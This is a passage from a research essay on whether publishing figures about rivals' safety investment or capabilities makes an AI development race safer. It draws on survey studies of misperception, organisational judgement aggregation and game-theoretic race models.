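These results suggest that competitors may ignore a figure for safety investment if they have to piece it together from several annual reports, but use it if someone states it directly. Using the figure doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast, though. Students who saw the number were exactly right 6 times out of 48, compared with 10 out of 48 for those who had to work it out, and their average error was slightly larger. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that the students who saw the number relied too heavily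 on a small sample. A report covering four firms could likewise mislead readers about an industry of sixteen.

### Many say yes and few give

Most research on how people misjudge each other's support for climate action measures what people say they would do. *People systematically under- and overestimate public engagement in climate action* (Tiede, Maur and Betsch, 2026) also measured what people did. Its five surveys covered more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States (Milligan, 2026, *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*).

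In the first survey, participants said whether they would donate 1 per cent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, and then had the chance to do so. They also estimated how many others had said yes and how many had donated.

| | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% |
| Donated | 4% | 23% |

Participants slightly underestimated others' willingness but overestimated their giving almost sixfold. The second survey offered people in Germany a chance to join or fund a legal complaint demanding stricter climate policy. In the third, participants completed pages of an online task to raise money for WWF and guessed how many pages others had completed. They also estimated support for eight climate policies and how common various personal habits were. For both, they tended to overestimate the share of people when it was small and underestimate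 it when it was large.

Tiede and colleagues explain much of this as regression towards the middle, which the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* describes as people mentally shifting extreme values "towards the centre". Someone with only a vague impression of how many people donate may reasonably shift their guess towards a more typical share. They will then overestimate rare behaviour and underestimate common behaviour, without being cynical or naive about other people.

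The middle need not be 50 per cent. In the first survey, people guessed 34 when the truth was 37, which is slightly further from 50. A straight line through the two pairs of figures in the table is

estimate = 21.7 + ⅓ × true share (in per cent),

and the estimate equals the truth at 32.5 per cent. A line always fits two points, so this only illustrates the idea, but it shows how a single habit of estimation could produce errors in both directions.

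Regression towards the middle could also explain part of the results of the shower study, in which people underestimated first one majority and then the opposite one. But it cannot explain why people who make different choices give different estimates. Milligan reports that participants who were already active on climate, or who discussed and read about it more, gave higher estimates of support in all cases. Their own behaviour or the people they spent time with seem to have influenced their estimates as well.

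### Good news about willingness, bad news about conduct

In the last two surveys, one group of participants learned that 68 per cent of people were willing to donate, a second learned that 4 per cent had donated, and a third learned nothing about others. According to Milligan, only the 68 per cent message made people more likely to say they would donate. But the University of Erfurt says that correcting misperceptions did not increase willingness to donate. Neither reports an increase in actual donations.

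The study found no clear effect on donations, but it may have missed one. When only about 4 per cent of people donate, a group of 500 contains about 20 donors, and two such groups would differ by five or more donors about half the time by chance. Tiede told Milligan that more people might give if they had longer to decide and could choose the charity. Mauro Bertolotti, a social psychologist who was not involved in the study, doubted that such simplified measures reproduce the way people decide to donate.

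Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that survey researchers have found correlations between what people say they would pay and what they give to climate charities. Even with such a correlation, many people who say they would pay may not do so. If all of the 4 per cent who donated had first said yes, stated willingness would predict donations, but only about one in nine of those who said yes would have donated.

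Publishing a figure could encourage or discourage investment in safety, depending on whether it measures willingness or conduct. Suppose that 80 per cent of competitors would invest in safety if enough others did, but only 10 per cent invest now. If they misjudge one another according to the line above, they would put the willing share at 48 per cent and the investing share at 25 per cent. They would learn from the published figures that more competitors are willing to invest than they thought, but that fewer are investing. If safety investments are strategic complements, an accurate report of the investing share could therefore persuade some current investors to stop.

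People who shift their guesses towards the middle overestimate contribution when few people contribute. Accurate figures would therefore discourage such a group most, even though it is the one that most needs more contributions. When nearly everyone contributes, the same tendency leads people to underestimate contribution, so disclosure encourages a group that is already doing well.

Many correction experiments assume the direction of people's error. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* describes a common design in which participants estimate how many people in their country regard climate change as a global emergency, then see the real percentage. This design assumes that most people guess too low, and anyone who guessed too high receives discouraging news.

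The same paper describes another message, that a growing number of people are taking action. An industry in which few firms invest could also publish a rising trend, if there is one, but readers would almost certainly want to know the current level too. In *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?*, a review of the research, Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025) recommend information about such trends for people who are simply misinformed. They expect it to do less for people who have a motive for their mistake, such as wanting to excuse their own inaction.

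### When correction changed behaviour

Impakter's *Spiral of silence* describes an experiment in which correcting people's beliefs about others' views increased their giving. Participants divided money between themselves and a climate charity, and the researchers paid out the money for some of them, chosen at random. On average, people gave away about half. Participants had guessed that 61 per cent of people thought citizens should try to fight the climate crisis. When they learned that the true figure was 79 per cent, they gave $16 more each.

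Several differences from the WWF surveys might explain why this correction worked. Participants were dividing money provided by the experiment, while WWF donors had to give up part of their household income. Participants could also respond by giving a little more, whereas 1 per cent of income is a fixed and fairly large amount. Finally, the correction was about what people thought citizens ought to do. People can endorse such a view without giving anything up, and a larger majority supports it than is likely to support any action that requires a sacrifice.

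Information about behaviour can also change behaviour, but in either direction. In a University of Bath study described in *Understanding water use in private settings*, researchers recorded the length of students' showers for several weeks, then told each student that their showers were longer or shorter than average. The researchers assigned these messages at random, so the students' real habits could not explain the difference in how they responded. Students told they were above average began to take shorter showers, and those told they were below average began to take longer ones.

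Publishing an industry average for safety investment could have the same double effect. Firms below the average might feel pressure to catch up, while firms above it might conclude that they are spending more than they need to. If every firm moved halfway to the average, the differences between firms would halve, but total investment would not change.

Surveys outside the laboratory also link beliefs with contributions. In a global study that Fallucchi and colleagues cite, people were nearly half a percentage point more likely to contribute for each additional percentage point of willingness they perceived in others. People may contribute because they expect others to, but false consensus would produce the same correlation if people who are willing for other reasons assume that everyone else is too. Only experiments that change beliefs can separate these explanations, and their results are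 mixed.

Fallucchi and colleagues model a reason for individuals to follow others that does not depend on a threshold. People feel discomfort when they contribute less than they believe others do on average, and the discomfort grows with the square of the difference. Take a person with 10 to spend who would earn the most by contributing nothing. For one moderate strength of discomfort, the model implies that this person contributes 2.8 if they expect others to give 3, and 5.4 if they expect others to give 6. The discomfort thus makes contributions strategic complements. This motive may be absent in a firm that answers to its shareholders.

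## Do organisations believe about rivals what their staff say in surveys?

Individuals' beliefs about one another matter in a race only if they influence what firms do. An organisation's belief about its rivals is the estimate it bases its decisions on, which may differ from every employee's survey answer. Suppose a firm sets its safety budget at $10 million plus half of what it expects its average rival to spend. If it budgets $14 million, it is acting as if its average rival spends $8 million. Its staff might say $16 million in a survey. If they are right, someone reading the survey would conclude that the firm has nothing to learn, but accurate information would lead it to raise its budget by $4 million.

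We can't infer a firm's beliefs about its rivals from its safety budget without knowing how it makes decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm cuts safety whatever it expects of its rivals, so its expectations can't be inferred from the cut. Some firms may not use any estimate of rivals' behaviour. A manager who adds 5 per cent to last year's safety budget has not considered rivals, but could still give a number in a survey. In such a firm, publishing rivals' figures would not correct a belief, but it might prompt managers to start thinking about rivals.

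*Collective Wisdom*, a paper on how groups reach judgements, argues that a group can form beliefs only if it has an organisational structure for forming them, such as a voting procedure. This includes courts and expert panels but excludes a crowd of pedestrians. In a firm, the structure might be a board vote, a planning memo or the chief executive's decision, and switching from one to another can change what the firm believes even if nobody in it changes their mind.

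### Three directors and a rival

Suppose three directors have to judge whether a rival will invest in safety. They agree that it will if and only if it can invest and wants to.

| | Can the rival invest? | Does it want to? | Will it invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

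The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each director's are consistent. List describes the same pattern in a court of three judges and notes that the philosopher Philip Pettit saw it as a dilemma for any group that forms collective judgements.

If the directors vote only on the last question, the firm expects its rival to cut safety. If they vote on the first two questions and infer the answer to the last from the results, the firm expects its rival to invest. In the coordination game, where a firm does best to match its rival, it therefore cuts safety under the first procedure and invests under the second. Under either procedure, one in three directors would say in a survey that they expect the rival to invest.

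No voting rule fully solves this problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their earlier proof that no procedure can generally produce consistent collective judgements while meeting some minimal conditions. In essence, the procedure must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, give every member equal weight and treat every question the same way. A firm gives up equal weight if its chief executive's opinion prevails, while a board that settles the first two questions and derives the third from them no longer treats every question the same way.

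The same difficulty arises when directors give probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. Suppose Director 1 thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the rival can invest and a 95 per cent chance that it wants to. Director 2's figures are 95 and 30 per cent, and Director 3's are 30 and 95. If each director treats the two questions as independent and multiplies the probabilities, their estimates that the rival will invest are 90, 28.5 and 28.5 per cent, which average 49 per cent. But if the firm first averages the directors' answers to each question, it gets 73 per cent for both, and multiplying these gives 54 per cent. Only the second figure is above one half, so whether a firm in the coordination game invests depends on whether it averages before or after multiplying.

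The same conflict can be more common in a large workforce than on a small board. If each of three directors independently has a 60 per cent chance of saying yes to each of the first two questions, their majority answers conflict about 12 per cent of the time. Among thousands of employees with the same tendencies, about 60 per cent would say the rival can invest and 60 per cent that it wants to, but only 36 per cent would say both. A conflict is almost certain, so the survey's result depends on which question employees answer.

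### One informant for a whole firm

Surveys of firms often have only one respondent per firm, whose personal error can be mistaken for the firm's. Suppose that rivals spend 10 per cent of their budgets on safety, and every firm correctly assumes this when it plans. One employee at each firm answers the survey, and about half of them guess too low and half too high. A researcher might conclude that half the industry underestimates its rivals. Publishing the true figure would correct the respondents without changing any firm's budget.

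If four people answered for each firm and made independent mistakes, the standard deviation of their average error would fall to 2 points. But colleagues read the same news and hear the same rumours. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation for four answers would be about 3.2 points, and adding more respondents could not reduce it below about 2.8.

Even a perfectly measured average of employees' beliefs about rivals would not show what the firm assumes when it sets its budget. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the people who set the budget what figure, if any, they used for rivals and how a different figure would have changed their decision.

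### Who answers and who decides

Opinions about AI safety vary greatly with a person's job. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. For the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the average rating was 3.27 among academics, 3.57 among industry professionals and 1.57 among safety researchers. The last figure is rough because only about ten respondents were safety researchers. The statement was about the danger of AI and not about rivals, but the large difference suggests that a company's safety team might be a poor guide to what its other departments think.

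Researchers at AI companies may also hold different views from those at universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical that AI progress would accelerate explosively. A survey that recruits mainly from universities could therefore misjudge how urgent the race looks to people inside the companies.

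The people who worry most about safety may not control the budget, but some who do are also worried. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi saw their support as evidence that such concern was stronger than people had thought. But the signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of staff.

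The statement's signatories also asked for less than a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them. Wildeford said they wanted the world to have the tools for a pause but did not want a pause itself.

Some signatories expressed beliefs about rivals in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. If he is right, the statement could change what companies expect of one another even though most signatories already shared its concerns. Neither comment includes an estimate of how much any company spends on safety.

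### The missile gap

People within one organisation can hold very different estimates of a rival because they see different evidence or have different interests. The American dispute over a "missile gap" is an example. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958, the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962.

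The agencies behind these joint assessments disagreed. By 1960, Air Force intelligence expected several times as many Soviet missiles as Army and Navy intelligence did, with the Central Intelligence Agency in between. The Air Force ran most of the bomber and missile programmes that a large Soviet force would have justified, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of secret photographs from U-2 spy planes, which most of the politicians arguing about the gap had not seen.

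In June 1961, the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet force had 50 to 100 launchers. In September, after studying new satellite photographs, they reduced this to between 10 and 25. Historians now generally put the true number at about four.

A survey of American officials in 1960 about the size of the Soviet missile force could have produced almost any answer, depending on how many of them worked for the Air Force. Averaging their estimates would not have shown what the government believed, because the president and Congress decided what to build. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after better information had led its agencies to conclude that there was no missile gap. The deployment is therefore poor evidence of what the government believed about the Soviet force.

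The dispute was about capability, which satellites could photograph. A rival's safety investment is harder to observe. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, could only roughly estimate how many people at AI companies work on safety, and suggested they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Executives may know more about rivals from investors or people they have hired, but that knowledge may not reach the employee who answers a survey.

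### What staff can safely say

Employees may also say less in public than they believe. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee then wrote in a group chat that staff had all been saying the same thing and that it was now public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, said people had kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist or extreme.

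Some of the obstacles are legal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after the media revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit what people may say against the company. Two people told the Irish Times article's reporters that companies also feared trouble under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, if they agreed among themselves to slow down. That fear could make executives reluctant to write down what they expect of a rival.

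An anonymous survey would reduce these pressures on individuals, but it would not necessarily reveal the estimate of rivals' safety spending that the firm acts on. Staff who are free to speak may mostly describe their own fears. Jon Benton, another employee who left Anthropic, warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. His warning concerns what companies ought to spend, and it could be true whether Anthropic's leaders overestimated or underestimated their rivals' safety budgets.

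### What surveys of AI researchers ask

Several large surveys have asked AI researchers about risk and policy, but none appears to have asked staff to estimate how much rival companies invest in safety. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to questions about benefits, harms, training data, regulation and responsibility. When respondents could name the one thing about AI that worried them most, about 11 per cent named malicious use, 3 per cent existential risk, and only 0.2 per cent international competition or conflict.

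These answers would be weak evidence about competing firms even if the questions had been about rivals. The researchers collected them in June and July 2024, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The response rate was also low, at 7.6 per cent according to O'Donovan and colleagues and 4 per cent according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own survey. Both figures fit the reported numbers, since 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited (7.6 per cent) started the survey and the analysis used answers from 4,260 (4.3 per cent).

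The research group AI Impacts asks mainly for forecasts. Its 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 researchers (15 per cent of those contacted), asked about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Researchers may forecast catastrophe because they think companies do poor safety work or because they think the technical problem is hard, so we can't infer from their forecasts how much they think rivals spend on safety.

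Other surveys cover what companies should do or which dangers matter most. GovAI's *New Survey* recorded whether experts agreed with 50 statements about what companies building artificial general intelligence should do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of risks in their own fields, then chose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. The results of a survey about rivals could depend just as much on its format.

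In the closest survey question to one about rivals, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) asked 524 researchers in 2019 how much they trusted particular organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well, while Facebook scored lowest of the American companies. Researchers who had been undergraduates in China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than those who had been undergraduates in the United States did.

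Trusting a company's intentions is different from estimating its safety budget. A researcher could trust DeepMind and still think it spends little on safety. Zhang and colleagues also found that 68 per cent of respondents wanted the field to prioritise safety more than it did. This preference would help rivals coordinate only if firms did not already know about it and if researchers' preferences influenced their employers' budgets.

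### Would the leaders pause if others did?

Chief executives have real power over budgets, but their public statements are also an uncertain guide to what their companies believe. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would prefer AI to advance more slowly. They were less aligned on a pause. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Transformer reports no such answer from Amodei.

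Amodei did, however, describe what he expected of rivals in a joint session with Hassabis. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he argued, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. A survey question about "your rivals" in general would not have separated his optimism about Hassabis from his pessimism about the adversaries.

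Transformer describes the executives as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. Their statements fit a coordination game equally well. In both games, players would rather everyone held back than nobody did, so a player in either could sincerely support a universal pause. To tell the games apart, an interviewer would have to ask whether a company would still hold back if all its rivals had already paused and it could carry on without punishment. It would do so only in the coordination game.

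In June 2026, Anthropic made a more explicit conditional statement as a company. According to a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same and systems existed to verify this. Anthropic was predicting its own behaviour, not making a binding commitment. That week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

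The leaders' positions had moved closer together by September. In his essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in risk prevention was not enough. Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees that his company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. A survey of these companies in January could therefore have been out of date by September.

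Despite their public agreement, Altman and Amodei deeply distrusted each other, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*. It also reported that some employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down. If both claims are right, a staff survey could find broad support for a joint slowdown at both companies while each chief executive made plans assuming the other would break the agreement.

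## Can revealing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

Competitors usually know more about each other's capability than about each other's safety budgets, because they can test rivals' released products. In the best-known formal models of risky races, publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on how close the competitors are and how reliably the better performer wins.

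### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system fails, every team suffers a disaster.

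A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival's system works. Enmity, η, measures how much a team minds losing. When η is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when η is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that η is 0.9 and that the leader is ahead by 0.09. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.41. The laggard's payoff would then be almost 0.41, compared with 0.05 if it let the leader win. The leader would respond by cutting its own safety, and the cuts would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.1. The laggard would then have to cut its safety to 0.01 to overtake, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because its payoff would be 0.01 either way.

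In general, if the leader's safety is *s* and its lead is Δ, the laggard gets about *s* − Δ by overtaking and (1 − η)*s* by losing. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/η, so the leader's safety is

the smaller of 1 and Δ/η.

The risk of disaster is 90 per cent when the lead is 0.09, but zero when the lead is 0.9, because the leader can then adopt full safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and can be careful, while weak teams take risks to have any chance. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), up to 1. If the teams do not know even their own capability, they all choose μ/(2η), again up to 1. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average risks for two teams when η is 0.9.

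| Maximum capability, μ | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities private | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 1.2 | 33% | 58% | 56% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Risk falls as μ rises because dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's performance, which matters less when capabilities differ widely. It falls faster when capabilities are private, because the race is then dangerous only if the winner is weak, which requires every other team to be weaker still. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. The difference grows with the number of teams. With five teams and a μ of 10, the risk is 0.3 per cent if capabilities are private and 20 per cent if they are public.

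### Why ignorance is safest

The average risk can rise when teams know their own capability, even though this knowledge lets a strong team be careful. When no team knows its capability, all choose the same safety level, and performance varies as widely as capability does. Once teams know their own capability, the stronger ones give up part of their advantage to be safer. This brings their performance closer to that of weaker teams, which makes cutting corners more rewarding for everyone.

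When two teams race with enmity (η) at 0.9 and each knows only its own capability, each extra unit of capability adds 0.53 to a team's safety and only 0.47 to its performance. Performances therefore fall within less than half the range they would cover if both teams chose the same safety level, and a small cut in safety is about twice as likely to change who wins. If the maximum capability (μ) is 1.44, a team of average capability chooses a safety level of 0.38, compared with 0.8 when neither team knows any capabilities. The winner is usually more capable than average, but its expected safety is still only 0.51.

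No disclosure policy could create this safest condition, because it requires firms not to know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. A company that regularly tests its models against its rivals' is much better informed. If companies keep secrets from one another, each still knows its own capability, so the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge. Real races mix the two, because rivals can examine released models but often not internal ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes this difference in its model of how races develop over time.

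### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They keep the payoffs of the earlier model but drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. A state with a performance lead of *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At an *m* of zero, the race is a coin toss. At an *m* of 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one, and the leader's safety tends to the smaller of 1 and Δ/η.

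Luck weakens the race to the bottom between close rivals. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable and both choose safety *s*. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth η*s*. But it already wins half the time, and in those cases the cut makes its own system more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

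*s* = 2/(*m*η),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Solving the model for other leads in the same way, with η at 0.9, gives the following risks when capabilities are public. They follow from the model's payoffs but are not the paper's own figures.

| Decisiveness, *m* | States level | Lead of 0.09 | Lead of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 6 | 63% | 62% | 17% |
| 20 | 89% | 87% | 14% |
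| Without limit | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Publishing capabilities thus leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety to win if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plot of average risk for μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

As luck plays a larger part in who wins, safety rises faster in races where both states' capabilities are public than in races where each state knows only its own. This is because luck matters most between close rivals, who also choose the least safety. A state that knows only that it is weak expects to face a stronger rival, so a little more luck hardly changes its chances and gives it little reason to stop cutting safety. When the outcome depends almost entirely on luck, cutting safety gains nothing, and both states choose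 full safety whatever they know.

The paper also gives a condition for the limiting case without luck, and this condition does not fit its figure. It says that public capabilities are riskier than private ones if μ is greater than

((1 + η)³ + η²)/(3η),

which is 2.84 when η is 0.9. The figure's μ of 1.44 falls well short. The cube appears to be a mistake, because the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the same expression with a square, which lowers the cut-off to 1.64. Even the corrected version applies only when μ is at least 1 + η, here 1.9. Below that, a direct comparison puts the crossing point at about 1.44, almost exactly the figure's value, so without luck private and public capabilities are equally risky there. The extra danger from publicity in the figure therefore arises in races that are highly decisive but still leave something to chance.

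The switch at 6 depends on the chosen values of μ and η, and nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest *m* is low early in a new field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once the remaining steps are clear. In a blog summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively favour revealing capabilities at the early stage. They also point out that leading AI companies regularly published capability results while still investing significantly in safety, which the model without luck does not predict. Luck could explain this, but so could customers who demand safe products. The three researchers warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

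### When losing matters less, or losers cause disasters

A close race is less dangerous if firms lose less when a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) takes the model without luck and adds an agreement that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms regard money going to those causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The agreement then reduces an enmity of 0.9 to an effective 0.56. With a known lead of 0.09, the leader's safety rises from 0.1 to 0.16.

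Making capabilities public can also make it easier for competitors to reach an agreement. Bova and colleagues find that firms would often accept a wider range of agreements once they know who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* also notes that secrecy can interfere with building trust, but its comparison of risks assumes that teams make no agreements, so it leaves out this benefit of openness.

A large known gap may not make a race safer if the laggard is desperate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by the same three researchers in which a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe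 Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option.

The loser's system can also cause a disaster, for instance during a test. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. As the loser's weight rises, each state bears less of the consequences of its own caution and invests less in it. When capabilities are unknown, luck plays no part and the other values match those in the figure, the risk rises from 20 per cent if only the winner's safety counts to 56 per cent if both count equally. In the paper's simulations, risk also rises in the private and public conditions.

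### Do historical races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases, which provide more evidence about speed and secrecy than about safety. They present the space race as a public race between close rivals, which their model predicts will be dangerous. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower made the programme a priority again, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. This shows that news of a rival's capability can speed up a race. Showing that it also reduced safety would require evidence that engineers skipped tests or accepted larger risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race probably carried less risk than many other technology races.

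The paper uses South Africa's nuclear weapons programme as its example of close rivals whose secrecy prevented a race, but its account names no close rival that was trying to build a weapon first. South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, without prompting rivals to build their own. The powers that opposed the programme, the United States and the Soviet Union, had had nuclear weapons for decades. Compared with them, South Africa was far behind and working in secret, and in the model, such a state takes large risks. Secrecy may well have protected the programme from sanctions and prevented imitation, but neither effect involves the trade-off between safety and performance.

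For large gaps, the paper contrasts the missile gap, in which the United States wrongly thought it was behind, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries know they are behind and do not race. The treaty also gives these countries access to civilian nuclear technology, and those that break it risk retaliation, so they might hold back even if they did not know how far behind they were.

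The development of the atomic bomb fits the claim about decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. The project's scientists calculated that the first test was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, and it went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might.

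It is less clear whether better information about Germany would have slowed the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### Publishing failed attempts

Competitors can also disclose what they have learned about the technology itself, including that an approach does not work. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) models two firms, each deciding when to launch the same kind of project. Launching costs 0.7. A good project pays 1 to the firm that launches first, and a bad one pays nothing. Half of all projects are good. While a firm waits, it tests the project. If the project is bad, the tests may reveal a fatal flaw, in which case the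 firm drops out.

If firms publish their failures, each learns from both sets of tests. As long as neither reports a flaw, both become confident quickly, and fear of losing the race makes them launch as soon as the project is expected to break even. If failures stay private, a firm learns only from its own tests. It must also consider that if its rival hasn't launched, the rival may have found a flaw and quit. Being first is therefore a bad sign, a problem economists call the winner's curse. With these numbers, a firm waits at least twice as long before launching as it would if failures were public.

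Firms use the extra information from publication to launch sooner, not to make fewer mistakes. With or without publication, a firm launches 43 per cent of the bad projects, and each firm's expected profit is zero. Publication makes society worse off if, with these numbers, the harm to others from a bad launch is more than 2.3 times the benefit to others from a good one. Even then, society loses only because the same expected harm arrives earlier, so publication would make no difference if society gave future harm the same weight as present harm.

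The published version, *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025), treats disclosure as irrelevant to welfare when firms are alike and the winner takes everything. Rules that promote disclosure uniformly can lower welfare when firms differ in how much they disclose, because welfare is highest when they differ most. If firms choose their own disclosure policies, Bobtcheff and colleagues find that a moderate subsidy works best. The 2021 version adds that publication is more likely to help when the second firm to launch also earns something.

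These results give only limited reason to keep safety failures secret. In the model, a flaw always ends the project, so a firm cannot use a rival's published failure to build a safer version. The model also assumes that a firm never launches a product it knows to be bad, but a firm under heavy competitive pressure might.

### Inferring capability from a safety figure

The race models cover disclosure of capability, and the launch model covers disclosure of test results. None of them covers disclosure of safety investment alone. But a firm's safety investment can depend on its capability, so rivals might be able to infer one from the other.

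Publishing safety levels has the same two opposing effects as publishing capabilities, because teams can infer capabilities from safety levels. In the two-team race without luck, a team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η). With η at 0.9, a rival that sees a safety level of 0.40 can multiply it by 1.9 to get a capability of 0.76. If the rival's own published safety level is 0.35, its capability is 0.665, and both teams know that they are only 0.095 apart. The leader then cuts its safety level from 0.40 to 0.11, provided the teams can still change their plans. If the rival's level were 0.10 instead, the gap would be 0.57, and the leader would raise its safety level to 0.63.

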